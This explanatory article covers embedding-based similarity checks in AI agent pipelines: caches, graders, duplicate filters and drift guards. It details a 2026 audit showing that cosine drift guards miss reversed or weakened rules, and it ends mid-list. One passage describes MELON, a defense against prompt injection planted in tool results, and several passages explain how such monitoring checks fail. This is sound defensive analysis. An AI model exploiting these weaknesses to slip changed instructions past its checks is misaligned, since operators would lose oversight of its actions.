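An incident record should list separately when the action occurred, when the first alert fired, when someone understood that alert, when the incident was contained, and when those affected were notified. All five times are public for the Hugging Face incident, and most of the delay came before anyone understood the alerts.

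A company can find such gaps without waiting for an incident. Infosecurity Magazine suggests taking one consequential action from the past week and using only existing records to establish which agent acted, what it could do, why it was allowed to act and what influenced it. The shop could pick a refund at random, ask an employee who didn't build the system to answer these questions, and measure how long it takes. On a quiet morning, the same employee should also stop the agent and check with the payment provider that no further refunds go out.

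## How similarity checks work and where they are used

Several checks in an agent pipeline test whether two texts are alike. For example, when the harness shortens a long prompt, it may reword the rule "Do not issue refunds over 200 euros without approval", and the shop needs to know whether the rule still means the same thing. Many systems use a similarity gate, which turns both texts into lists of numbers, calculates how close the lists are, and compares the result with a fixed cutoff.

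### From two texts to a decision

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder assigns to a text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. These are invented:

| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: "Do not issue refunds over 200 euros without approval" | (3, 4, 0) |
| B: "Refunds above 200 euros need approval first" | (4, 3, 0) |
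| C: "The parcel left our warehouse on Monday" | (0, 3, 4) |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C it is 12/25, or 0.48. A gate with a cutoff of 0.8 would accept B as a version of A and reject C. Some products report one minus the cosine and call it distance or drift, so a drift of 0.4 is a cosine of 0.6.

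### Why texts on the same topic score high

Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the two embeddings of a pair closer together and pushes them away from those of other texts, many picked at random. A random text is usually about something else, so the encoder can often distinguish it by topic alone. Training therefore does little to separate "refunds need approval" from "refunds don't need approval" unless the developers deliberately include such examples.

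The open-source library LlamaIndex includes a grader that compares an agent's answer with a reference answer. In LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, a guide to this grader, the answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue" and passes. According to the guide, the score mostly captures relevance, and both sentences are about the sky's colour. In another example, a refusal to answer scores 0.72 against a paragraph about the sky. Texts with little in common can score far above 0, so a score of 0.72 doesn't mean that two texts are 72% the same.

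### Speed, cost and repeatable scores

The main attraction is speed. In a demonstration from GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* (2023), a language model took 12.23 seconds to answer a question about GitHub. For three reworded versions of the question, a similarity check found the stored answer, and each reply took 0.21 to 0.64 seconds. This was one demonstration with a 2023 model, so the time saved will differ elsewhere.

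An LLM judge could compare the questions instead, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that waiting for its answer adds a model call to many requests and uses up much of the time the cache saves. An encoder can be small enough to run locally. The cache described in Cloud APIM's *Semantic cache* first looks for an exact match, then runs a small encoder without calling any outside service.

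The difference grows when there are many texts to compare. A memory with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs. Once the encoder has processed each note, a computer can calculate all the cosines in about a second. A judge that took 1.2 seconds per pair, like the one in Agent-Sentry, would need almost seven days if it handled them one at a time.

Scores are also repeatable, apart from tiny rounding differences, as long as the encoder and the texts stay the same. An auditor can recalculate a score if the record includes the encoder's version. However, a repeatable score can still be wrong. GPTCache's guide calls its distance-based scoring "simple, fast, but not very accurate" and recommends slower models that read both questions together.

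### Caches, duplicates and memory

A semantic cache stores earlier questions with their answers. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer. GPTCache sets the default cutoff at 0.8, but developers can choose how the score is calculated, so it isn't always a cosine. A comment in its source code describes the scale backwards, with no matches at 0 and every result a match at 1, so a developer who lowered the cutoff to make the cache stricter would let more matches through.

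LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* removes near-duplicate documents before they reach the model, with a default similarity cutoff of 0.95. This saves space in the prompt, but the filter could remove a document that differs in an important detail. Two versions of the shop's terms, for example, may differ only in whether customers have 14 or 30 days to return a lamp.

Memory stores also use similarity gates to decide whether two entries describe the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited similarity gates in agent software. One gate automatically merged entities, such as two records of a customer, at a cutoff of 0.95. Others in memory code had cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.40.

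### Grading answers

LlamaIndex's grader has a default passing cutoff of 0.8. The guide lowers it to 0.6 in the yellow-sky example, but the answer would have passed at either setting. Google Cloud also offers a check called "semantic similarity", but it grades consistency on a scale from 4 (fully consistent) to 0 (contradictory). A deployer can't tell from the name whether a check measures similarity or consistency.

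Ragas is a set of measures for systems that retrieve documents and have a model answer from them. One of these, answer relevance, measures whether an answer addresses the question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, calculate it in three steps:

1. A language model reads only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it could be answering.
2. An encoder produces embeddings of these questions and of the original question $q$.
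3. The score is the average cosine between the original and the generated questions:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q,q_i)$$

Suppose a customer asks when her refund will arrive, and the agent answers "within 4 days" although the shop's terms specify 14 days. The model might generate "How long does a refund take?", which is close to her question, so the false answer gets a high score. Answer relevance ignores factual accuracy by design, and a separate measure checks the answer against the documents.

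Es and colleagues tested the measure on 50 questions by comparing a normal answer with a deliberately incomplete one. In 78% of cases, the measure gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators preferred. The test shows that the measure can often rank two answers to the same question, but it doesn't show what score a single answer needs to be good enough, and Es and colleagues don't set a minimum.

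### Matching requests and tool calls

NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit for scripting checks around a model, can match a user's message to a standard intent such as "ask for a refund", which determines the rules that apply. Developers can have embeddings alone make this match, but NVIDIA's *Configuration File Reference* lists this option as off by default, with no default similarity cutoff. If a developer sets a cutoff and a message's similarity score falls below it, the toolkit uses a fallback intent or asks the language model, according to NVIDIA.

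API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* explains why a vendor might not provide a default similarity cutoff. API7's gateway blocks requests that resemble forbidden examples, and the operator has to set the cutoff because a similarity score is only meaningful for the encoder that produced it. The guide's sample value of 0.47 suits one encoder and one set of test requests, so an operator who changes encoders would have to measure again.

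*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares tool calls to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It runs the model a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content. If the second run produces nearly the same tool call as the first, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. MELON stops the agent when the cosine similarity between descriptions of the two calls exceeds 0.8.

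In tests with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 51% to between 0.95% and 1.11% at every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9. The exact cutoff probably matters little because the second run usually makes no tool calls when the content is harmless, which leaves nothing to compare. Zhu and colleagues also leave some arguments out of the comparison. For an email, they compare the recipient and ignore the text.

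MELON stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks, a false-alarm rate of 9.28%. In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, but the users would still have had to do the tasks another way. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls, so it loses much of the usual cost advantage of a similarity check.

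### Drift guards and the 2026 audit

A drift guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and fires if they are too far apart. The production guard that Frias audited fires when drift exceeds 0.4, which means a cosine similarity below 0.60. The shop's rule could therefore change considerably before the guard fired, and in Frias's tests the guard caught none of the changes in meaning.

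Frias found 36 possible similarity gates with a keyword search and opened 11 of them. Nine were real gates with fixed cosine cutoffs, which varied widely, from 0.30 to 0.95. This shows that such gates exist in released software. The count can't be used to estimate what share of agent systems use them, because the 11 were not a random sample and no second person classified them.

### Same topic or same meaning

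High similarity scores for texts on the same topic are a problem only for some decisions. If an employee searches for the approval rule, a page saying that refunds no longer need approval is a good result. LangChain's *EmbeddingsFilter* returns the 20 closest documents by default and requires a similarity cutoff only if the developer removes that limit. But a drift guard should never accept "refunds need approval" and "refunds no longer need approval" as equivalent.

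Comparing wording also helps find near-copies, provided someone checks the differences before deleting anything. The table lists what each use needs and the consequences of its errors.

| Use | Shipped cutoff | What has to match | If the gate wrongly accepts a match | If it wrongly rejects one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | None, top 20 | Topic | An irrelevant page takes up space in the prompt | The agent lacks a page it needs |
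| Removing duplicates (LangChain) | 0.95 | Wording and facts | A document with different terms disappears | The model reads the same text twice |
| Reusing answers (GPTCache) | 0.8 | The correct answer | A customer gets the answer to another question | One unnecessary model call |
| Merging memory (one audited system) | 0.95 | The person or fact | Two customers' histories become one | Duplicate entries remain |
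| Grading answers (LlamaIndex) | 0.8 | Meaning | A wrong answer counts as correct | A correct answer counts as wrong |
| Answer relevance (Ragas) | None | The question addressed | An evasive answer scores well | A useful answer scores badly |
| Choosing a rule (NeMo Guardrails) | None | The user's intent | The wrong rule applies | A fallback rule or model call |
| Comparing tool calls (MELON) | 0.8 | The action | A harmless task stops | An attack succeeds |
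| Checking rewrites (drift guard) | 0.60 | Meaning | The agent follows a changed rule | An employee checks a harmless rewrite |

A high cutoff is safer for caches because a wrong rejection only leads to an extra model call, but in MELON a high cutoff lets more attacks through. Copying a cutoff of 0.8 from one use to another therefore makes little sense, even if both use the same encoder.

### A good ranking without a good cutoff

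Suppose the shop tests a drift guard on ten rewrites, five for each of two instructions. The scores are invented:

| Instruction | Rewrites that keep the meaning | Rewrites that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Privacy rule | 0.86, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.75 |

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the rewrites, without requiring a cutoff. It is the probability that a random faithful rewrite scores higher than a random changed one. Five faithful and five changed rewrites make 25 pairs. Each of the three faithful refund rewrites scores higher than all five changed ones, and each of the two faithful privacy rewrites scores higher than three. The faithful rewrite therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

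Balanced accuracy measures how well a guard classifies rewrites at a particular cutoff. It averages the share of rewrites that change the meaning that the guard flags and the share of faithful rewrites that it passes. A guard that approves everything scores only 50%, even when changes are rare and its ordinary accuracy would be high.

| Cutoff | Changed rewrites flagged | Faithful rewrites passed | Balanced accuracy |
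|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.92 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.7 |

At a cutoff of 0.60, every score passes, so the guard does no better than chance despite the good ranking. At 0.80, it misses both changes to the refund rule. At 0.92, it catches every change but also flags 40% of the faithful rewrites.

With separate cutoffs of 0.92 for the refund rule and 0.81 for the privacy rule, the guard would get all ten right. No single cutoff can do this, because the changed refund rewrites score higher than the faithful privacy rewrites.

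### Learning a separate cutoff

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in semantic caches. In a test with 45,000 prompts, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and the best cutoff varied between stored prompts. vCache therefore learns a separate relation between similarity and correctness for each stored prompt.

The operator chooses a maximum error rate $\delta$. Whenever vCache calls the model, it also checks whether the stored answer would have matched the new one. From these results it fits an S-shaped curve that estimates the probability $p$ that the stored answer is correct at a given similarity. If $p$ is at least $1-\delta$, vCache reuses the answer. Otherwise, it calls the model with probability

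$$\tau = \frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}$$

For example, with a permitted error rate of 1% and $p$ = 0.95, $\tau$ is 0.8. The cache calls the model in 80% of such cases and reuses the answer in the other 20%. 5% of the reused answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. When vCache has few results to learn from, it uses a pessimistic estimate of $p$ and calls the model more often.

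In the paper's tests, vCache stayed within the chosen error rates, with up to six times fewer errors and twice as many reused answers as caches with fixed cutoffs. But on one benchmark, vCache was more cautious at permitted error rates below 1.5%, and fixed cutoffs sometimes did slightly better. The guarantee assumes that the S-shaped curve fits and that the mix of questions stays the same over time, which might not hold after the shop changes its refund policy.

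A reused answer counts as an error here if it differs from the one the model would give now, even if the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested its own version of such a cache, with a smaller encoder, and found that 62% to 92% of the reused answers did not match the true answers. The model's own answers were wrong about as often, so the cache was mostly repeating the model's mistakes.

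A drift guard would have trouble learning its cutoffs this way. A cache can call the model for a fresh answer to compare with the cached one, and for longer answers vCache has an LLM judge compare the two in the background. A person or an LLM judge would have to decide whether a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning, and the harness might rewrite the refund rule only a few times before the shop replaced it, leaving few examples to learn from.

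## Whether similarity checks detect a change of meaning

A drift guard relies on instructions whose meaning has changed scoring lower than faithful rewrites, but people's edits tend to produce the opposite. A writer usually reverses an instruction by adding, dropping or swapping one word, but replaces most of the words when restating it in fresh language.

Token-Jaccard measures the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Removing "not" from "Do not issue refunds over 200 euros without approval" turns the rule into an instruction to issue those refunds without approval, but the two versions share eight of nine words and score 0.89. "Any repayment above €200 needs a manager's sign-off first" means nearly the same as the original rule, but it scores 0 against it if the program counts "€200" as one word.

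In Frias's test texts, natural reversals had a token-Jaccard of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had about 0.06. He attributes the gap to the way speakers normally deny something, which is by adding to the affirmative sentence. Anyone who writes test cases in the ordinary way will therefore reproduce the gap. An encoder could still detect the change of meaning despite the shared words, and his August 2026 audit tests whether it does.

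### Separating wording from meaning

The audit uses four versions of each text, which cross the same or the opposite decision with close or distant wording. For the refund rule, they could look like this, with the token-Jaccard in brackets:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Do not issue any refunds over 200 euros without approval" (0.90) | "Any repayment above €200 needs a manager's sign-off first" (0) |
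| Opposite decision | "Do issue refunds over 200 euros without approval" (0.89) | "Agents may pay back any sum on their own authority" (0) |

The two texts in each column share about the same number of words with the original, so if an encoder scores the faithful one higher, word overlap can't be the reason.

Frias used two tasks. One was to tell whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Each task had ten original texts, or anchors, and each anchor had four versions, which made 80 pairs in total. He matched the overlap before loading any encoder, so no encoder's scores could influence the choice of texts. He then scored the pairs with seven encoders in nine configurations. One was the exact configuration the production drift guard uses, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with its embeddings cut to 256 numbers.

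This is a test of discriminant validity, which psychologists have required of their measures since the 1950s. A measure has discriminant validity if it tracks the property it is meant to measure rather than something else that usually accompanies it. Similarity checks are meant to measure agreement in meaning, but they may be tracking shared wording instead.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers who use embeddings to measure things like novelty or bias often skip this test and rename a convenient geometric quantity, usually cosine similarity, as the concept. Of the 17 influential papers they examined that propose such measures, 11 demonstrated discriminant validity only in part and 6 did not address it. These counts are weak evidence of how common the omission is elsewhere, because the papers were chosen for their influence and measure social concepts,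 not agent behaviour. Li and colleagues also list coding by independent raters as a future improvement. Still, a drift guard's developer makes the same mistake by labelling a cosine "drift".

### What the encoders tracked

All nine configurations distinguished close from distant wording almost perfectly when the decision was held constant (AUROC 0.975 to 1.000). The scores were this high partly because the two groups were so far apart in wording. When Frias compared texts whose overlap differed much less, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, so the cosine still followed the wording, but less exactly.

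The AUROC for telling the same decision from the opposite one when the wording was similar ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. The production configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440, close to chance. Restoring its embeddings to full length gave 0.490 and 0.550, so cutting them to 256 dimensions doesn't explain the failure by itself.

A respectable AUROC also didn't make a similarity score usable as a pass/fail check. The best cutoff for closely worded texts differed from the best one for distantly worded texts by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Frias applied five cutoffs from released software or vendor advice to every configuration and task, for 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525, barely above chance.

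Two of the library components from the previous section did poorly on the same texts at their default settings. LlamaIndex's grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's redundancy filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept in 20% to 90% of cases. The texts are deliberately hard, so deployers might see fewer errors on more ordinary documents. The developers of these components probably didn't know about the problem, because none of the four test suites that Frias read contained two texts with shared wording and opposite decisions.

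### Why an ordinary test set can give an AUROC of zero

Someone who tests a drift guard without this design will probably write a few natural reversals, which stay close to the original wording, and a few natural restatements, which depart from it. These examples fill only two of the four cells.

Frias simulated such a test with ten texts of each kind per task. Across the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the AUROC was 0.000 in 13 and at most 0.040 in the rest. At 0.000, the reversal scored higher than the faithful restatement in all 100 comparisons. The tester would conclude that the encoder rates opposites as agreeing, although some of these encoders reached an AUROC of 0.8 on the full design.

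A formula from Li and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose that an embedding consists of a part $c$ for the concept of interest and a part $z$ for everything else, such as topic and wording. The cosine of two texts is then

$$\cos = \frac{c_1\cdot c_2 + z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\|c_1\|^2+\|z_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_2\|^2+\|z_2\|^2}}$$

Let $c$ be a single number, 1 if refunds need approval and −1 if they don't, and let $z$ have length 5. The bottom of the fraction is then 1 + 25 = 26. With invented values for $z_1 \cdot z_2$, the four rewrites score as follows:

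| Rewrite | $c_1\cdot c_2$ | $z_1\cdot z_2$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close wording | 1 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Reversed, close wording | −1 | 24 | 0.88 |
| Faithful, distant wording | 1 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Reversed, distant wording | −1 | 15 | 0.54 |

When a faithful rewrite and a reversal are equally close to the original in wording, the encoder always scores the faithful rewrite higher, so the AUROC is 1. The ordinary test compares a reversal that is close to the original in wording, which scores 0.88, with a faithful restatement that is worded very differently, which scores 0.62. On that test, the same encoder gets an AUROC of 0.

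The same pattern appeared in the audit of real encoders, although none of them stores a decision in a single number. When Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases at a matched overlap of about 0.72, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Only 8 of the 18 such comparisons were clearly above chance, so the ability to tell reversals from paraphrases depends on the encoder.

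He misread the pattern himself in an early version of the study, claiming that reversals moved embeddings 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements did in all 180 cases. He had compared reversals worded close to the original with restatements worded far from it. When he matched them for wording, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons, and he withdrew the claim.

The inverted result still matters to a deployer because it may describe quite well how a guard will perform if the rewrites it sees resemble natural ones, even though it misdescribes what the encoder can represent. Whether they do is an open question, because the audit's changed instructions were written for the test rather than taken from the logs of a harness shortening its prompts. The harness's rewrites may keep more of the original wording than a full restatement does.

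A biased test set can also make a gate look better than it is. If the tester used near-copies as the examples that keep the meaning, and reversals in completely different words as the examples that change it, the same encoders would probably look almost perfect.

### The production drift guard

Frias tested the production guard on 56 instructions with a changed meaning and 15 faithful rewrites. The guard flagged none of them, so it missed every change of meaning and raised no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. The lack of false alarms doesn't show that the guard can tell faithful rewrites from changed instructions, because it flagged nothing.

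The guard caught none of the 56 cases, a result compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 5%. The changed instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, far above the guard's cutoff of 0.60. In one pair, the original instruction said "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The changed version told staff to administer the drug, and the pair scored 0.9608.

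A stricter cutoff would not have made the guard work, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, almost the same range as the unfaithful ones. Even when Frias picked the cutoff using the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other.

He also calculated an AUROC for each kind of change, once on texts from within the project and once on texts from a separate authoring session:

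| Change | Project's texts | Separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Similarity checks were worst at detecting weakened obligations and altered quantities, and both changes are dangerous in a rule about money. An agent could treat approval as optional if the rule became "Refunds over 200 euros should have approval", and a limit of 2,000 euros would allow refunds without approval on nearly everything the shop sells. Detection was close to chance for negation, the change that gets most of the attention in research on embeddings.

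The two sets of texts behind these figures were not matched for wording, so a value near 0 mainly shows that the edit was smaller than the faithful rewrites it was compared with. The value predicts how the guard would rank such texts, but it doesn't show whether the encoder distinguishes "must" from "should". There are also few examples of each kind.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias recorded his success criteria and predictions before testing two repairs. He fitted all parameters on the 80 matched pairs, then applied them unchanged to the drift guard's two sets of texts. He also had an earlier result for an entailment model, which takes two texts together and predicts whether the first implies the second.

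| Repair | Measure | Project's texts | Separate texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the best encoders in the audit | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decide from the cosine and the word overlap together | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace the cosine with an entailment model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The better encoder failed, as he had predicted, because a single cutoff still depends mostly on wording. The second repair gave the gate the word overlap between two texts so that it could allow for it, and he expected this to reach at least 0.70 on the separate texts. But the relation between overlap and meaning was different there. The project's faithful rewrites had a token-Jaccard overlap between 0.11 and 0.50, below the average of about 0.65 for changed instructions. In the separate set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so low overlap no longer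 distinguished them.

The two sets behind the drop in balanced accuracy from 0.750 to 0.533 contain few faithful rewrites, five in the first and ten in the second. One wrong verdict on one of them shifts balanced accuracy by 0.1 in the first set and 0.05 in the second. The confidence interval for the entailment model on the separate texts, 0.36 to 0.71, is also consistent with a modest benefit, so it is safer to conclude that the repair is unproven than that it can't work.

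One system that Frias examined projected its finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies, and ranked texts by distance there. If all the embeddings have the same length, as they usually do after normalisation, this produces the same ranking as cosine similarity. The embeddings all land at the same distance from the centre, so the hyperbolic distance between two of them always rises as their cosine similarity falls. Hyperbolic geometry can help when developers train the encoder in that space from the start.

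### How much weight one audit can bear

The audit is a preprint by a single author. With ten pairs per cell, most confidence intervals for a single encoder and wording group include the chance level. One annotator assigned the labels, although the published files have room for labels from others. One operator generated the texts with a single language model, and they are mostly short software and clinical instructions. The "separate" texts came from an isolated session, not an independent person. Only one deployed system went through the full test.

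Much of the checking was also automated. LLM agents reviewed the main claims but did not challenge the findings about cutoffs, test suites or hyperbolic projection. No human has repeated the review, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply since August.

However, Frias reports his failed predictions and withdrawn claims, and he has released the texts, code and results, so anyone can repeat the calculations on an ordinary computer. Some findings also depend little on sample size. For example, a guard whose cutoff lies far below every score it produces will not trigger, regardless of who labelled the texts. But the ranking of the encoders could easily change with another 80 pairs.

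### Negation in other tests

Language software had trouble with reversed meanings before LLM agents existed. Frias cites a 2019 study by Blagec and colleagues in which negated sentences and antonyms scored higher than truly similar sentences on every encoder tested, with average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999. In 2020, Ettinger, and separately Kassner and Schütze, found that the word "not" had little effect on the output of language models of the time. Hospitals' text-processing tools have used a separate program to detect negation since 2001.

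Newer encoders still have trouble with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested the bge, gte, e5 and mxbai families, all of which are also in the audit. The test used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a program added or removed a "not" in the first sentence of each pair. For pairs that people considered roughly equivalent, the encoders placed the original first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. For the pairs with the highest ratings, they placed it closer to its partner in 77.25% of cases.

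That is far from the complete inversion in the ordinary test set, and shared wording may explain the difference. One of Cao's pairs is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". They share five of ten distinct words, a token-Jaccard of 0.5. The full restatements in the audit averaged 0.06. A paraphrase that keeps half the words is more likely to score higher than a negation. Even so, bge-base scored this paraphrase at 0.88 and the negation at 0.96.

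In longer texts, a single "not" may change the similarity score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a sentence of about 40 words on funding for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. This is one pair with one encoder, but standing instructions often run to hundreds of words, and a guard that compares them as a single block could miss a changed limit in the middle.

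### Getting more out of the embedding

If encoders record negation but cosine similarity obscures it, a different way of comparing embeddings might recover it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found evidence that encoders that match captions to images do record negation. Adding "not" shifted a text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and in a similar direction for different concepts. The study attributes the failure to detect negation to the comparison rather than the encoder.

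Cao tries to use this information without retraining. A cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding. The method takes examples that each contain a text, a paraphrase and a negation, calculates how much each term helps the paraphrase outscore the negation, and gives the helpful terms more weight. Cao reports significant improvements on negation tasks. The original embedding remains available for search, where topic matters more. But the weights come from examples, as the failed gate's parameters did, so they would also need a test on texts from another author.

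Retraining the encoder is the more thorough option. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained an encoder to place each sentence's negated version farther from the original and its hedged version ("probably", "it seems") closer. After training, the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

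On NevIR, a benchmark in which a system must rank two documents correctly for each of two opposing queries, the encoder improved from 8.1% to 40.6%, though it still fails most of the time. Random guessing gives 25%, so the original encoder did much worse than chance. The new encoder's average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, which is a reason to keep a separate encoder for search.

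The treatment of hedges is a bigger concern for a drift guard. Frias suggests building on this work and notes that changing "must" to "should" is a kind of hedging. But Truong and colleagues trained their encoder to score hedged sentences as similar to the original, and their list of hedging words includes both "must" and "should". The training could therefore make a weakened refund rule score as more similar to the original, in the category where the production guard did worst. A drift guard needs an encoder trained to treat such a change as a difference.

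### False answers and invalid links

Researchers also use similarity to catch hallucinations, answers that the retrieved documents don't support. They assume that a false answer will be less similar to the documents than a true one. Sinha (2025) tested this in *The Semantic Illusion* with a score that combined embeddings, an entailment model and word-level matches, and set the cutoff for each dataset so that it caught about 95% of the false answers.

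| False answers | False-alarm rate at about 95% caught |
|---|---|
| Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |
| Answers and summaries by several models | 88% |
| Subtle errors written by ChatGPT | 100% |

Testing on swapped answers makes a gate look more accurate than it is, because an answer to a different question uses different words, so the score separates it easily. ChatGPT's false answers resembled the true ones in topic and style, and the cutoff that caught about 95% of them also flagged all the correct answers. Embeddings alone gave the same 100% false positive rate. The 50% figure for biographies is rough because 92% of those texts contained errors, leaving only about 19 correct ones.

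GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge to detect ChatGPT's errors, had a false-alarm rate of 7%. Sinha calls this proof that reasoning can solve the task, but the judge caught only 67% of the false answers. At the same catch rate, the embedding method would have had a false-alarm rate of about 78%.

*LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy, 2026) is a more distant comparison. GPT-4o proposed links between scientific concepts, such as "requires" or "enables", and experts judged 429 of them. Five similarity measures, including word overlap and two encoders, did not separate the valid links from the invalid ones, with AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.511.

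That result is not as bad as it sounds, because all 429 pairs had already passed a filter that kept only the most similar tenth of candidates, and a measure can hardly rank pairs by a quality they all share. When Hayouni and colleagues added 500 random pairs as further invalid cases, the better encoder reached 0.673. The same filter had cut 800,000 possible pairs to 95,000 before the expensive model read any of them, so similarity was useful for finding candidates, although it didn't help to decide between them.

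Entailment models did little better in these studies. Combining two of them lowered the false-alarm rate to 57% while catching 93% of ChatGPT's errors. In the ontology study, an entailment model gave justifications for valid links an average score of 0.976 and those for invalid links 0.970. The tasks differ too much for a general verdict on entailment models, but such models may not measure what a drift guard needs.

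### Checking a rewritten rule

Frias advises developers to treat a cosine cutoff as a check on wording and never to rely on it alone when the decision has to stay the same. He also recommends testing the exact encoder and settings on matched pairs before release, adding cases with shared wording and opposite decisions to the test suite, and having someone other than the gate's builders write some of the test texts. This advice is sound even if his figures are somewhat off, because a matched test takes little effort and would also show developers if their encoder does work.

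For the decision itself, he suggests using a judge that reads both versions together, and only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch. Reading both texts together does seem to help. When Truong and colleagues put both documents in the prompt of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, it ranked 74% of the NevIR cases correctly, compared with 41% for their retrained encoder.

Language models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The share of cases in which a model repeated its original answer ranged from 37% to 71%, and was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These results are a good reason not to assume that a recent model will notice a missing "not", though they aren't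 error rates for a judge, because comparing two instructions is a different task from answering an odd question.

The shop can avoid most of the problem by not rewriting the rule. When the harness shortens the prompt, it can copy the standing instructions word for word, and a plain text comparison will then catch every change, including "must" to "should" and 200 to 2,000. If a rule has to be reworded, code can compare the amounts, and an employee can approve the new version once before any agent uses it. Only text too long to copy unchanged, such as the conversation history, then needs a check of meaning.

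## Validating the other measures: LLM judges, drift scores and failure attribution

Developers who need to check meaning usually use an LLM judge. Like a drift guard, a judge can respond to a text's length or tone instead of the fault it is meant to find. Scores for how far an agent has strayed from its goal, and tools that identify the step responsible for a failure, carry the same risk. Anyone who acts on these results needs evidence that they reflect what they are meant to measure.

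In social science, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as loyalty to a goal. A measure has construct validity if it tracks the construct, and it is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. A judge that flagged every reply over 100 words would be reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of false promises. Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems in 2021. In Frias's summary, they argue that many harms come from a mismatch between the construct developers have in mind and how they measure it.

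### Seven steps before a judge decides anything

Suppose the shop wants a judge to flag replies in which the agent promises something the shop's terms don't offer, such as a refund within 4 days instead of 14. It could validate the judge as follows:

1. Name the property in one sentence. "The reply commits the shop to something its terms don't offer" will do. "Poor reply" would mix false promises with rudeness and bad spelling.
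2. Write the decision rule, including the awkward cases. The shop has to settle whether "you should have your money soon" is a promise, and whether a promise still counts if the agent corrects it in the next message.
3. Have at least two people label the same replies without seeing each other's labels or the judge's, and report how often they agree.
4. Build matched pairs that separate the property from whatever else might drive the verdict. "Your refund will arrive within 14 days" and "Your refund will arrive within 4 days" have the same tone and length, but only the second is a false promise.
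5. Test the judge on replies that somebody else wrote. Frias's combined gate, for example, looked usable on his project's texts but not on separately written ones.
6. Choose the cutoff by what each kind of error costs.
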